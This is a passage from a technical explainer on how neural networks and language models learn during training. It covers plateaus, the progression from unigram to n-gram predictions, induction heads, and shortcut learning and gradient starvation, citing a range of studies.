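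Representations also become very similar early in the training of larger models, though this stage can be brief. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, Gopalani and Hu found that the similarity between representations rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. In the 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo-2, it was 0.93 at step 150 and had fallen to 0.43 by step 600.

### A plateau for each amount of context

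When more than one earlier token matters, training can plateau several times. Edelman and colleagues reported this in 2024 for a task called learning in-context n-grams. Each sequence follows its own randomly drawn rule for which token comes next, so the network has to work out the rule from the sequence itself. Their transformers began with uniform predictions, then moved to unigram predictions, based on how often each token had appeared in the sequence so far, and then to bigram predictions, based on what had followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

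Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain why training slows at each stage. The slope of the loss for any weight $\theta$ is an average over sequences of the network's error multiplied by its sensitivity to that weight:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = E\left[\sum_j (p_j - p_j^*)\,\frac{\partial \log p_j}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability the network gives to token $j$, and $p_j^*$ is the true probability given the whole sequence. Suppose the network makes the best possible prediction from the last token alone. In a group of sequences that follow the same rule and end in the same token, it gives each answer too much probability in some sequences and too little in others, depending on the earlier tokens. These errors average to zero because the network predicts the correct average for the group. If its sensitivity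 also depends only on the rule and the last token, all the errors for a given answer have the same multiplier, so they still cancel. The loss then has zero slope with respect to every weight, even though many individual predictions are wrong. With the product label, the errors cancel in the same way when the network predicts zero.

Varre and colleagues construct weights for a simplified two-layer transformer that meet this condition. The attention head that would fetch an earlier token outputs zero, and the weights that would read its output are also zero. Neither has a gradient because the other is zero, as with $a$ and $c$.

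These points are "near-stationary" because the gradient reaches zero only as the sequences become infinitely long and the attention weights infinitely large. The proof also uses the average loss over all possible data, with no weight decay (a common rule that shrinks the weights during training). It doesn't show that training will reach these points or how long it will stay near them.

Their experiment fills part of that gap. They trained the simplified transformer on sequences of 32 tokens in which the next token depended on the previous two. At first, both heads in the first layer spread their attention evenly. At the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, and finally one head shifted to the token before that. The data didn't require this order, since the two tokens were equally informative. Under some assumptions, a predictor that uses only the more distant token is also near-stationary,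 so the theory doesn't explain why the nearer one came first.

### Is anything being learned while the loss is flat?

Even with a product label, only weights that act directly on the output have zero slope. Weights inside a hidden unit can have a small nonzero slope, because the unit's activation function combines its inputs nonlinearly.

Barak and colleagues give a formula for this signal. In a small example, a single ReLU unit starts with a weight of 1 on each of five inputs, and the label is the product of two of them. If the loss is minus the label times the output, its slope is −3/16 with respect to each of the two relevant weights and +1/16 with respect to each of the other three. Gradient descent therefore raises the relevant weights and lowers the rest, although this unit could never compute the label by itself. The difference between the two slopes shrinks roughly as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$,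 where $n$ is the total number of inputs and $k$ is the number of relevant ones. With three relevant inputs, doubling the total number of inputs halves the difference, and detecting it then takes about four times as many examples.

Their experiments are consistent with slow accumulation. In a million trials, no run finished almost at once, as some would by luck if training were a random search. Runs with the same starting weights also finished at similar times, even with different training examples. And while the loss was flat, the largest change in any weight since the start of training kept growing.

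Training doesn't always plateau when the label is a product of inputs. When Barak and colleagues replaced ReLU with a power function in sufficiently wide networks, the error began to fall immediately. With two relevant inputs $x$ and $z$, each equal to $1$ or $-1$, this happens because $(x + z)^2 = 2 + 2xz$ already contains the product.

Gopalani and Hu found that between steps 50 and 150, the share of attention on the correct positions rose noticeably while the loss barely changed. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, found no such visible build-up in a small attention network. Each sequence contained eight items with their labels, drawn from 32 possible labels, followed by an item that the network had to label by finding its match. The network first learned to guess among the eight labels in the sequence, which raised its accuracy from about 3%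 towards 12.5%. The attention patterns that find the matching item appeared only when accuracy later jumped.

The guessing stage still seemed to help. Reddy removed it by putting every possible label in every sequence, so that guessing among the labels present gave no advantage. Only two of six runs then found the solution, though six runs are few and the change also altered the task. In Reddy's simplified model, guessing strengthens the output layer, which gives attention a larger gradient, much as a larger $c$ makes $a$ grow faster. In the experiments with invented biographies, the early stage made the next step harder, because it drew attention away from the names the network would need later. Learning the marginal prediction can evidently help or hinder the next step, depending on which weights it changes.

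Averages can also hide sudden changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) split the loss on arithmetic and English text into parts for groups of similar examples. It found abrupt improvements on some groups that didn't show up in the overall loss curve.

### When context never settles the answer

Some inputs stay ambiguous however much context the network uses. After "the cat sat on the", the next word could be "mat", "floor" or "couch". This is the kind of ambiguity that Zucchet and colleagues mean by the "curse of ambiguity". In their simplest model, $k$ of the $d$ words in the vocabulary are equally likely to come next. The excess loss, meaning the loss above the lowest possible value, is approximately

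$$\ln\frac{d}{k} - \frac{t}{k} \;\text{ early in training,} \qquad \frac{k}{t} \;\text{ late in training}$$

when $k$ is much smaller than $d$. The term $t/k$ is the early slowdown already described, which arises because each word appears less often. Late in training, the excess loss with ten possible words is still ten times as large as with one, and random variation in which word appears adds further error.

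To test this, they trained small transformers on artificial text generated from the three-word statistics of a collection of children's stories. Among equally common contexts, the networks predicted the next word less accurately after the more ambiguous ones. The results showed no sign of the early slowdown, possibly because even the shortest run was past that point.

The curse should apply only to the earlier stage, when the network is learning that a string's $K$ targets are equally likely. The selector leaves only one correct target, so the final prediction is unambiguous for every $K$. This would fit Sahasrabudhe's finding that the wait before a network uses the selector doesn't depend on $K$.

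Sahasrabudhe's comparison would hide a slowdown even in reaching the plateau. It fixes the number of combinations at 10,000, so a larger $K$ means fewer strings, and a string with 36 targets appears 7.2 times as often as a string with 5. By the formula, the network learns 7.2 times less from each appearance, so the two effects cancel. In the runs with 1,000 strings throughout, each string appeared equally often whatever the value of $K$, so a larger $K$ should have delayed both the network's arrival at the plateau and its departure.

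## Do language models learn word frequencies before context?

Language models of several designs learn how often words occur before they learn to use much of the preceding text. A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, often about 50,000 of them. Some tokens are far more frequent than others. The word "the" is about 50,000 times as common as a word that occurs once in a million words.

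An n-gram prediction is a useful yardstick for how much context a model uses. It takes the previous $n-1$ words and counts what followed them in the training text:

$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1},\dots,w_{i-1}) = \frac{\text{count}(w_{i-n+1}\dots w_i)}{\text{count}(w_{i-n+1}\dots w_{i-1})}$$

A unigram prediction ignores the previous words, so it is a language model's constant solution. The table shows which words different predictions make most likely after "The capital of Japan is the city of".

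| Prediction | Words it uses | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | None | Nothing (0.002% for every token) |
| Unigram | None, only overall counts | "the", at about 5% |
| Bigram | "of" | "the", the commonest word after "of" |
| 5-gram | "is the city of" | Names of cities |
| Full context | The whole sentence | "Tokyo" |

The 5-gram prediction uses only the previous four words, so it misses "Japan", which is five words back. All the n-gram predictions are marginal predictions, because they average over everything before the few words they use.

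We can expect a network to learn longer token sequences later because the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and about $3 \times 10^{23}$ sequences of five. Most of the five-token sequences never occur in the training text, and the network sees few examples of those that do.

### Early evidence from 611 words

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained two transformers and two LSTMs, an older recurrent design. One model of each design saw only the text before a word, and the other saw the text on both sides. At about 200 points in training, Chang and Bergen measured each model's surprisal on 611 words from a checklist used in research on children's first words. Surprisal is the cross-entropy loss on a word, in bits instead of nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

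Every word's surprisal started at about 14.9 bits, the value for a uniform guess. Many then moved towards the surprisal that the word's overall frequency would give, even when that was worse. The clearest example is "lollipop", on which the model became worse than chance before it improved.

A surprisal of 14.9 bits corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 30,000, so any word rarer than that loses probability when a model learns the frequencies. For a word that occurs once in a million tokens, the surprisal rises from 14.9 to 19.9 bits. Label B lost probability in the same way in the 90/10 example, but here thousands of words lose it at once.

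Chang and Bergen also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the models' full predictions were from the unigram and bigram distributions. In all four models, the predictions approached the unigram distribution, then moved away from it while still approaching the bigram distribution. Later they moved away from the bigram distribution too. Any model that gets better at English will become somewhat more like the unigram distribution, because common words really are common, but that wouldn't explain why the predictions later moved away from it.

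The bigram stage is more surprising in a transformer than in an LSTM, which reads tokens one after another. The transformers in this study started with random numbers to represent word positions, so nothing in their design favoured neighbouring words.

Word frequency alone explained 91–94% of the variance in when the models learned each word, but only about 1% of the variance in when children learned it. The words that all four models learned earliest included "the", "and" and "of", while children's first words included "ball", "daddy" and "woof".

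This comparison probably overstates the difference between models and children, because the study defined learning differently for each. Children had learned a word at the age when half of them said it. A model had learned a word once its surprisal was halfway between chance and the lowest value it reached. The LSTM's lowest surprisal for "for" was 4.4 bits, which puts the halfway mark at about 9.7 bits, or a probability of 1 in 800. "For" is more common than that in ordinary English, so a model could pass the mark by learning only word frequencies.

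### What the models write at this stage

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter transformer five times and looked at the text it produced. After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the output tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the outputs contained the phrase "of the first". The models generally wrote coherent sentences by step 10,000.

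The 99.8% figure comes from text that the researchers generated at a temperature of 0.3, so it is not the combined probability that the models gave those three tokens. This temperature raises every probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescales the results, so a token that is five times as probable as another appears about 210 times as often. A model whose probabilities match the word frequencies would therefore write almost nothing but the most common tokens.

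The models' surprisals most resembled unigram predictions at around step 1,000, after 33 million tokens. They most resembled bigram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram predictions later, in that order. The five runs were most similar to one another almost exactly when they were closest to the unigram predictions.

Chang and colleagues examined a million tokens in their original sentences to find what predicts when a model learns each token and how well the model finally predicts it. A token's frequency explained 76% of the variance in timing, and adding its 5-gram probability explained almost nothing more. For final surprisal, frequency explained 27% of the variance and 5-gram probability another 33%. Frequency is therefore the main predictor of when surprisal falls, but local context also has a large effect on how far it falls.

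The timing measure can mislead here too, because a token counts as learned early if the models soon reach their best score on it, even when that score is poor. The researchers picked out 122 tokens that were among both the earliest learned and the least likely given the four tokens before them. On 96% of these, the models never improved on chance by more than 5%.

### Three phases across 1,418 model snapshots

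*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) is the broadest study of these stages. The researchers analysed 1,418 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most of the model families were transformers, including Pythia. They also trained 18 small models, six each of transformers, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using standard attention. The researchers trained all three designs on the same text in the same order.

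The test material was a set of more than 110,000 words in sentences that did not occur in any model's training data. For each snapshot, the researchers fitted the equation

$$\log P_{\text{model}} \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log P_{\text{unigram}} + \beta_2 \log P_{\text{5-gram}} + \beta_3\,\text{similarity}$$

where similarity measures how close a word's meaning is to that of the words before it. They rescaled all the variables so that the coefficients were comparable.

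The same three phases appeared in every model. First, the unigram coefficient $\beta_1$ rose sharply from about zero, while the 5-gram coefficient $\beta_2$ stayed near zero or dipped slightly below it. Then $\beta_1$ fell and $\beta_2$ rose steeply. Finally, the coefficients began to level off. When the researchers looked at each n-gram length separately, the correlations with the model again peaked in order of length.

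At the peak of $\beta_1$, the three predictors together explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. This close fit doesn't establish that the models had reached the unigram distribution. If a model's log-probability for every word were half the unigram log-probability plus a constant, the correlation would be perfect, but the model would give common words far too little probability. The Kullback–Leibler measurements on the four earlier models are better evidence on this point because they compare the probabilities themselves.

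The models also used some context in the first phase. The similarity coefficient $\beta_3$ rose at the same time as $\beta_1$, so the models were already starting to favour words related to the topic. Word frequency could explain part of this rise, since one of the two similarity measures correlated with it at 0.67 to 0.69. But the rise also appeared with the other measure, whose correlation with frequency was only about half as strong. A network can start using topic words, like "marinated" in the "lamb" example, as context early in training.

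Model size affected how far the models moved away from word frequencies more than whether they went through the phases. Larger models ended with a smaller unigram coefficient and a larger 5-gram coefficient. The variance explained by the three predictors also fell furthest after its peak in the largest models, though never below 50%. Larger Pythia models generally reached each phase sooner, but in a pair of GPT-2 models, the smaller one did.

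Even late in training, the models gave frequent words more probability than the words' 5-gram probabilities alone would predict. Michaelov and colleagues describe this as overweighting, but it may not be a mistake, because 5-gram counts are often tiny and a good predictor would compensate by using a word's overall frequency. To show that the extra weight is excessive, researchers would have to compare the models' predictions with the words' true probabilities, which nobody knows for natural text.

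From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of the researchers' own models correlated with one another at 0.93 or more, even across designs. But the Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so all the evidence from large models comes from transformers.

Many public checkpoints start too late to show the first phase in full. The earliest one for OLMo-2 1B, a language model with a billion parameters, comes after about 3 billion tokens, so *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) repeated the start of its training from random weights. In each of nine test tasks, the model had to choose which of two entities was larger on some measure. Within 200 steps, its choices on seven of the tasks followed the entities' frequency in the training data, and they still did at step 1,000.

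### From "the" to "Tokyo"

*LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) presents a tool for following a single prediction through training. It uses the logit lens, which applies a model's final readout to the numbers in each layer to show which token would come out. At the last layer, this is the model's actual prediction.

At training step 16, a Pythia model with 70 million parameters gave almost uniform predictions. By step 64, five tokens (the comma, "the", the colon, the line break and "and") accounted for 67% of the top predictions across all layers and positions in 16 prompts. That share fell to 36% by step 512.

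For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", the probability of "Tokyo" stayed near zero until about step 1,000. The probability of "the" peaked in the middle of training and then declined. "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000, but it was behind for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000. It was the top prediction at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints, and its probability at the end of training was 8.2%.

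The timing was different in the other two models, and it didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. "Tokyo" first came top at step 72,000 in the 14-million-parameter model and at step 32,000 in the 160-million-parameter one. For a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" never came top in the two smaller models. In the largest, it first did so at step 32,000 but had dropped to third place by the end of training.

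These demonstrations use a few chosen prompts, and even in this one the stages are hard to tell apart. "The" is the most common word both overall and after "of", so its peak could come from unigram or bigram prediction. A high probability for "Tokyo" also doesn't prove that the model was using "Japan", because a model that had learned to put a common city name after "city of" might produce the same result. Replacing "Japan" with "France" at each checkpoint would distinguish between these two explanations.

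### Do the models compute n-grams?

A model can produce probabilities that correlate with bigram probabilities without having any part that computes them. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for such a part directly. They froze a trained model and searched for a small set of weights that would reproduce bigram predictions when they set nearly all the others to zero. (They left the token embeddings and normalization layers intact.)

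They found such subnetworks in every model they tried. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings produced surprisals that had a correlation of 0.96 with bigram surprisals, compared with 0.63 for the full model. Most of these weights were in the first feed-forward layer. Removing the subnetworks from the full models badly damaged their predictions, so the models depended on them.

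The search can create some of the effect, because it selects weights for their ability to make bigram predictions. Chang and Bergen found fairly good bigram subnetworks even in untrained models, particularly when they added trained embeddings. The removal experiment is more convincing evidence that the trained models use these weights.

The subnetworks also lasted well beyond the bigram stage. In Pythia 1B, they reproduced bigram predictions best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigram predictions. The model apparently kept improving its bigram statistics while other parts of the network added to or overrode them.

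### What the first gradients write into the weights

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived formulas for the weights of a transformer early in training. Their model has attention layers but no feed-forward layers, and its weights start close to zero. After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the output matrix, which turns the current token into scores for the next one, is approximately $s\eta\bar{B}$, where

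$$\bar{B}_{ij} = P(i)\left(P(j \mid i) - \frac{1}{V}\right)$$

Here $P(i)$ is the frequency of token $i$, $P(j \mid i)$ is how often $j$ follows $i$, and $V$ is the vocabulary size. The expression in brackets is the softmax error, the actual share minus the predicted one, for a model that still gives every token the same probability. The first gradient updates therefore fill this matrix with bigram statistics, with the largest entries for common tokens.

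After $s$ training steps, the bigram table has grown roughly in proportion to $s$, the value matrices to $s^2$, and the weights that determine which positions attention draws on to $s^4$. The value matrices determine what information attention passes on, and they combine the bigram table with a record of which tokens tend to occur anywhere earlier in the text. As in the two-weight model, each part gets a useful gradient only once the parts after it have started to grow.

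Im and colleagues' proof covers only about five steps at the settings of their first experiment, but the approximation held for much longer in practice. With a learning rate ten times as high, the measured weights still had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the predicted ones after 100 passes through a collection of children's stories. By then, the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35 nats. In Pythia-1.4B, they found strong agreement in almost every layer early in training, which then gradually weakened.

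The formulas start with bigrams and contain no unigram stage. This is consistent with the experiments on linear networks, in which networks without bias terms skipped the constant solution when their inputs had nothing in common. The simplified transformer also has no bias terms and gives every token its own separate input. Ordinary language models represent each of tens of thousands of tokens as a list of only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. These lists overlap, which probably lets the network adjust its predictions for all tokens at once.

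### Induction heads

Bigram statistics from the training data can't help when a text has its own pattern. Suppose "Potter" is the most common word after "Harry" in the training data, and a model is processing an article about Harry Truman. The most frequent answer is then wrong, but an induction head can use context to predict the right one by copying "Truman" from earlier in the article.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers work together to predict that a repeated token will be followed by the same token as before. The first head copies information about each token to the next position, so when "Harry Truman" appears in a text, the position of "Truman" records that "Harry" came before it. When "Harry" appears again, the second head attends to that position and copies "Truman". The mechanism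 also works on random tokens, so it can't depend on a stored table of word pairs.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from a longer context by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the gap widened abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, at the same time as induction heads formed. They have strong causal evidence from small models, where removing the heads reduced the benefit of context. For large models, their evidence that these heads account for most of the benefit is mainly correlational.

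The number of tokens at which this happens depends on the training settings. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to 35 models:

$$U \propto \frac{1}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $U$ is the number of training steps before the heads form, $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is the length of each sequence. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by about 23%, but it raises the number of tokens by about 55%. Model size had no significant effect between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

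For induction heads to form, copying from earlier in the text also has to improve the model's predictions. When Aoyama and colleagues reduced the share of sequences that contained a repeated pair of tokens, the induction heads became weaker. No induction heads formed when the sequences were 16 tokens or shorter.

For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, the formula predicts that induction heads appear after roughly 400 to 500 steps, long before the bigram subnetworks in Pythia 1B were at their best at step 4,000. So although the models' predictions go through the stages in order, the mechanisms behind them develop partly at the same time.

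### What about words with several meanings?

These findings don't establish that a model first treats "lamb" as meat everywhere and only later learns that it can be an animal. In their study of 611 words, Chang and Bergen found that the models learned longer words sooner. They suggested that short words take longer because they tend to have more meanings, but didn't include the number of meanings in their analysis. The later study of a million tokens found that, after allowing for frequency, models learned tokens later when their neighbours were more varied. The effect was tiny, and a word can have varied neighbours without having several meanings.

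Rivière and Trott come closest to a direct test. They used human ratings of how closely related a word's two uses are in pairs of phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". At each Pythia checkpoint, they measured the distance between the model's two representations of the shared word and calculated how much of the variation in the ratings these distances explained.

This share rose sharply at steps 1,000 and 2,000, after 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, was close to its final value of 15% by step 2,000. Larger models kept improving, and the best reached about 60%, compared with 64% for agreement between people.

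At about the same time, certain attention heads began to attend from "lamb" to the word before it. When Rivière and Trott disabled these heads, performance fell more than when they disabled other heads in the same layer. The effect was clear in the smallest model but very small in one with 410 million parameters, where other heads may serve the same function.

Some of these heads did something simpler than disambiguation. When the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two main heads in the smallest model attended mostly to "of", the word just before "lamb". The other still attended to "friendly". Several heads in the larger model also kept attending to the informative word.

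The timing fits the n-gram stages, since a bigram prediction of what follows "lamb" can't use "marinated". But the study measured whether a model's representations of the two uses differed, not which meaning the model assumed before they differed or how common each meaning was in the training data.

*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) considers how often different senses occur. It tested seven models on "may" and "must", which can express permission or obligation but also possibility or inference. Extra context helped the larger models substantially, which suggests that they can override an existing bias towards one sense. Because the models had already finished training, the results don't show the order in which they learned the senses.

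The evidence that language models learn a word's most common meaning first is therefore indirect. A direct test would need checkpoints from the first few thousand training steps and a word whose meanings occur in known proportions, as in the 80/20 "lamb" example. If the pattern holds, a model should at first follow "friendly lamb" with words that suit meat, and its loss on sentences containing that phrase should rise before it falls.

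## Is this where shortcut learning comes from?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in all the cases that matter. A network that relies on a shortcut uses its input, unlike a network at the constant solution. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training pictures show the bird against a matching background of water or land. A network can do well on these pictures by using only the background, but then misclassify a duck in a forest.

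The proposed link is that shortcuts and the constant solution both lower the average loss quickly because they suit most examples. If the two kinds of bird are equally common, the constant solution is 50/50, with a loss of 0.693 nats. A network that uses only the background can give the matching bird a probability of 95%, which lowers the average loss to 0.199 nats. The pictures that don't match are only 5% of the data, but they have a loss of 3.0 nats each and make up 75% of the remaining loss, much like label B in the 90/10 example. Such a network gives one answer for every picture with water and another for every picture with land, so it has in effect learned a separate constant solution for each background.

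Networks can learn shortcuts without first going through a stage where they give the same answer to every input. They learn shortcuts even on balanced data, where a constant answer gives no advantage under cross-entropy. Any link between the two must therefore come from a shared cause, such as a tendency of gradient descent to first learn whatever helps with most examples. That would explain why shortcuts appear early, but not why some last until the end of training.

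### How a shortcut can block a better feature

A shortcut can keep a network from learning a better feature by making its answers confident too soon. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an example depends only on the margin $m$, the score of the correct answer minus the score of the other one. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and the size of its slope is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

At a margin of 0, where both answers are equally probable, the slope is 0.5. At a margin of 4, where the correct answer has a probability of 98%, the slope is about 0.018, or 28 times smaller. So an example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently has almost no effect on the weights, whichever feature produced the confidence.

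If the background matched the bird in every training picture, the margins would keep growing and all the slopes would shrink towards zero. The bird's shape would then get hardly any gradient, even though it predicts the label just as well.

Exceptions limit this effect. When 5% of the pictures don't match, the margin from the background alone settles at $\ln 19$ (about 2.9). The slope there is 0.05 on each matching picture and 0.95 on each exception. For the background, the two groups cancel, so its influence stops growing. The bird's shape is right in both groups, so for shape they add up to 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. The background therefore leaves 19% of the original gradient for shape, which can still drive learning. With 1% exceptions, only 4% would remain.

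Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. In their model, every example of a class has one informative feature, and a fraction $r$ of the examples also has a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class. Training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. They prove that an example with only the second feature then gets a probability of at most

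$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-r\ln\left((1-\delta)/\delta\right)}}$$

When $r$ is 0.1 and training stops at 99.99%, the limit is 72%. The second feature gets fewer updates because it is rarer, and those updates are smaller because the first feature has already raised the margin. Longer training raises the limit, but $\delta$ would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ for the limit to reach 99%.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a collection of photographs. A network trained on the altered pictures got every altered test picture right, but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. The researchers conclude that the network never learned the other features, but the result shows only that brightness largely determined its answers. Brightness was both easy to extract and present in every picture, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two mattered.

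*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two features whose learning is coupled, in networks trained using cross-entropy with weight decay and so wide that they behave like linear models.

The paper's simplest experiment uses two classes of points in a plane, arranged so that only a curved line can separate them. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could narrowly separate the classes. The network then relied on horizontal position and ignored vertical position, which left its boundary very close to some of the points. Longer training, Adam, and several common ways of restraining a network's weights didn't change this. A penalty on large output scores restored the curved boundary, as we would expect if excessive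 confidence was the obstacle.

### A shortcut alongside XOR

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows a two-layer ReLU network through training without simplifying it to a linear model. Every input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $1$ or $-1$. The label is $-x_1x_2$, the XOR of the first two numbers. The shortcut is the third number, $x_3$, which equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. The two labels are equally common, and each training step uses fresh examples.

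In a very short opening phase, each unit's weight from $x_3$ takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. In the second phase, these two weights make each other grow, and the shortcut weights increase exponentially. The weights for $x_1$ and $x_2$ can grow at a similar proportional rate in this phase, but they start much smaller because neither input alone predicts a product label. By the end of the phase, the network's answer is $x_3$ on nearly all inputs.

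The third phase takes up most of the training time. The growth of a shortcut weight $w$ in one step is now roughly proportional to

$$w\left(1-\lambda-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the average margin that the shortcut produces. Growth slows as $\gamma$ rises, and stops at $\gamma = \ln((1-\lambda)/\lambda)$. With 10% exceptions, this is $\ln 9$, exactly where the output biases stopped in the 90/10 example. Meanwhile, the signal for XOR shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\gamma}$, as in the account of gradient starvation.

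LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when the correlation is maximal, which they define as $\lambda$ shrinking towards zero faster than $1/\log d$ as the inputs get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. This is true even after as much training as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. The theorem doesn't cover longer training, so it establishes a delay but leaves open whether the network would eventually learn XOR.

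In simulations with 100 inputs, the network learned XOR when $\lambda$ was constant and large enough. The shortcut weights grew, then shrank, and around step 500 several units began to respond to the product. At large values of $\lambda$, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly, but the shortcut remained in the weights because different units had specialised in the two features.

For this case, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer a simplified model of a single unit. Once the shortcut has settled, the weight for XOR grows exponentially at the rate

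$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

The factor $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is the total gradient left for the better feature, which was 0.095 in the bird example. The table shows the formula's results for an XOR weight that starts at 0.01. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Exceptions | Margin from the shortcut | Growth rate $R$ | Time until XOR overtakes the shortcut |
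|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.40 | 13 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.014 | 404 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 0.0018 | about 3,100 |

Each tenfold cut in the number of exceptions makes the wait five to eight times as long, so in practice whether a shortcut is temporary can depend on when training stops. The formula is unreliable when exceptions are nearly as common as the rest, because it ties the size of the unit's output weight to the shortcut. As $\lambda$ approaches one half, the predicted growth rate falls to zero, even though there is almost no shortcut left.

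### Is overconfidence the whole explanation?

A network can fit the exceptions to a shortcut without learning the better feature. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reports this in a linear task with a perfectly reliable feature and a less reliable shortcut. The trained model used the shortcut for most examples and memorized the rest. Its training loss was about $10^{-9}$, so training hadn't stalled at a high loss, but the model did worse than chance on test data where the shortcut's relation to the label had flipped.

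The paper attributes this to a preference for large margins. When a model can separate the training data, further training with cross-entropy pushes it towards the classifier that gets the largest margins from weights of a given size. The shortcut in this task had larger input values than the reliable feature, so it needed less weight to provide the same margin. For example, a feature with values ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight.

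This model had a fixed set of training examples, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar's network was trained on new ones at every step, so it couldn't memorize the exceptions. That may be why it eventually learned the better feature. The gradient from exceptions helps only if it leads to a feature that also works on new examples.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that large margins can't be the only cause of shortcut learning. They study the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example affects the network's outputs on others. They split the kernel into eigenfunctions, which are patterns across the data that a wide network learns independently of one another. The larger a pattern's eigenvalue, the faster the network learns it. For linear networks, they prove that patterns tied to large clusters of examples have large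 eigenvalues. If most of the pictures in a dataset fall into one cluster with water backgrounds and another with land backgrounds, the patterns learned fastest reflect the backgrounds. Networks learn the constant solution early for a similar reason.

They also calculate how much each pattern matters after training has finished. Suppose each cluster's average input is at a right angle to the others. Under squared error, the final weight on cluster $k$'s direction has the size

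$$\frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{V+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\|\mu_k\|$ is the length of its average input and $V$ is the average variance within clusters. Compare a shortcut cluster that holds 45% of the data with a cluster of exceptions that holds 5%, both with average inputs of length 1. If $V$ is 0.5, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the shortcut direction has about five times the influence. If $V$ is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83, which is nearly equal.

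More training can't remove the imbalance in this model, because these weights already give the lowest possible loss. The model still makes errors on the exceptions, but correcting them would raise the loss on the larger cluster by more than it would lower the loss on the exceptions. This mechanism differs from one in which a shortcut lasts because the gradient vanishes on confident examples.

The penalty on large scores proposed in *Gradient Starvation* doesn't solve this problem. Lim and colleagues prove that as the penalty gets stronger, the balance between features in a linear network approaches the balance under squared error, where the shortcut still dominates. In a small experiment with a ReLU network, a strong penalty moved the decision boundary in the same way.

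Their evidence from larger networks is less direct. In a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, shortcut labels for Waterbirds and CelebA matched the kernel's leading patterns better than the true labels did. But the researchers constructed these shortcut labels by hand after inspecting the network's predictions on test images. The match is useful to know about, but a stronger test would be to predict the shortcut before training.

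### Does frequency decide which feature comes first?

A network doesn't always learn the most frequent feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024) separate two properties of a feature: predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built artificial data in which every example contained two features, so neither was more frequent. The more predictive feature predicted the label 90% of the time. They made the other feature, the shortcut, more available by multiplying its values by a constant.

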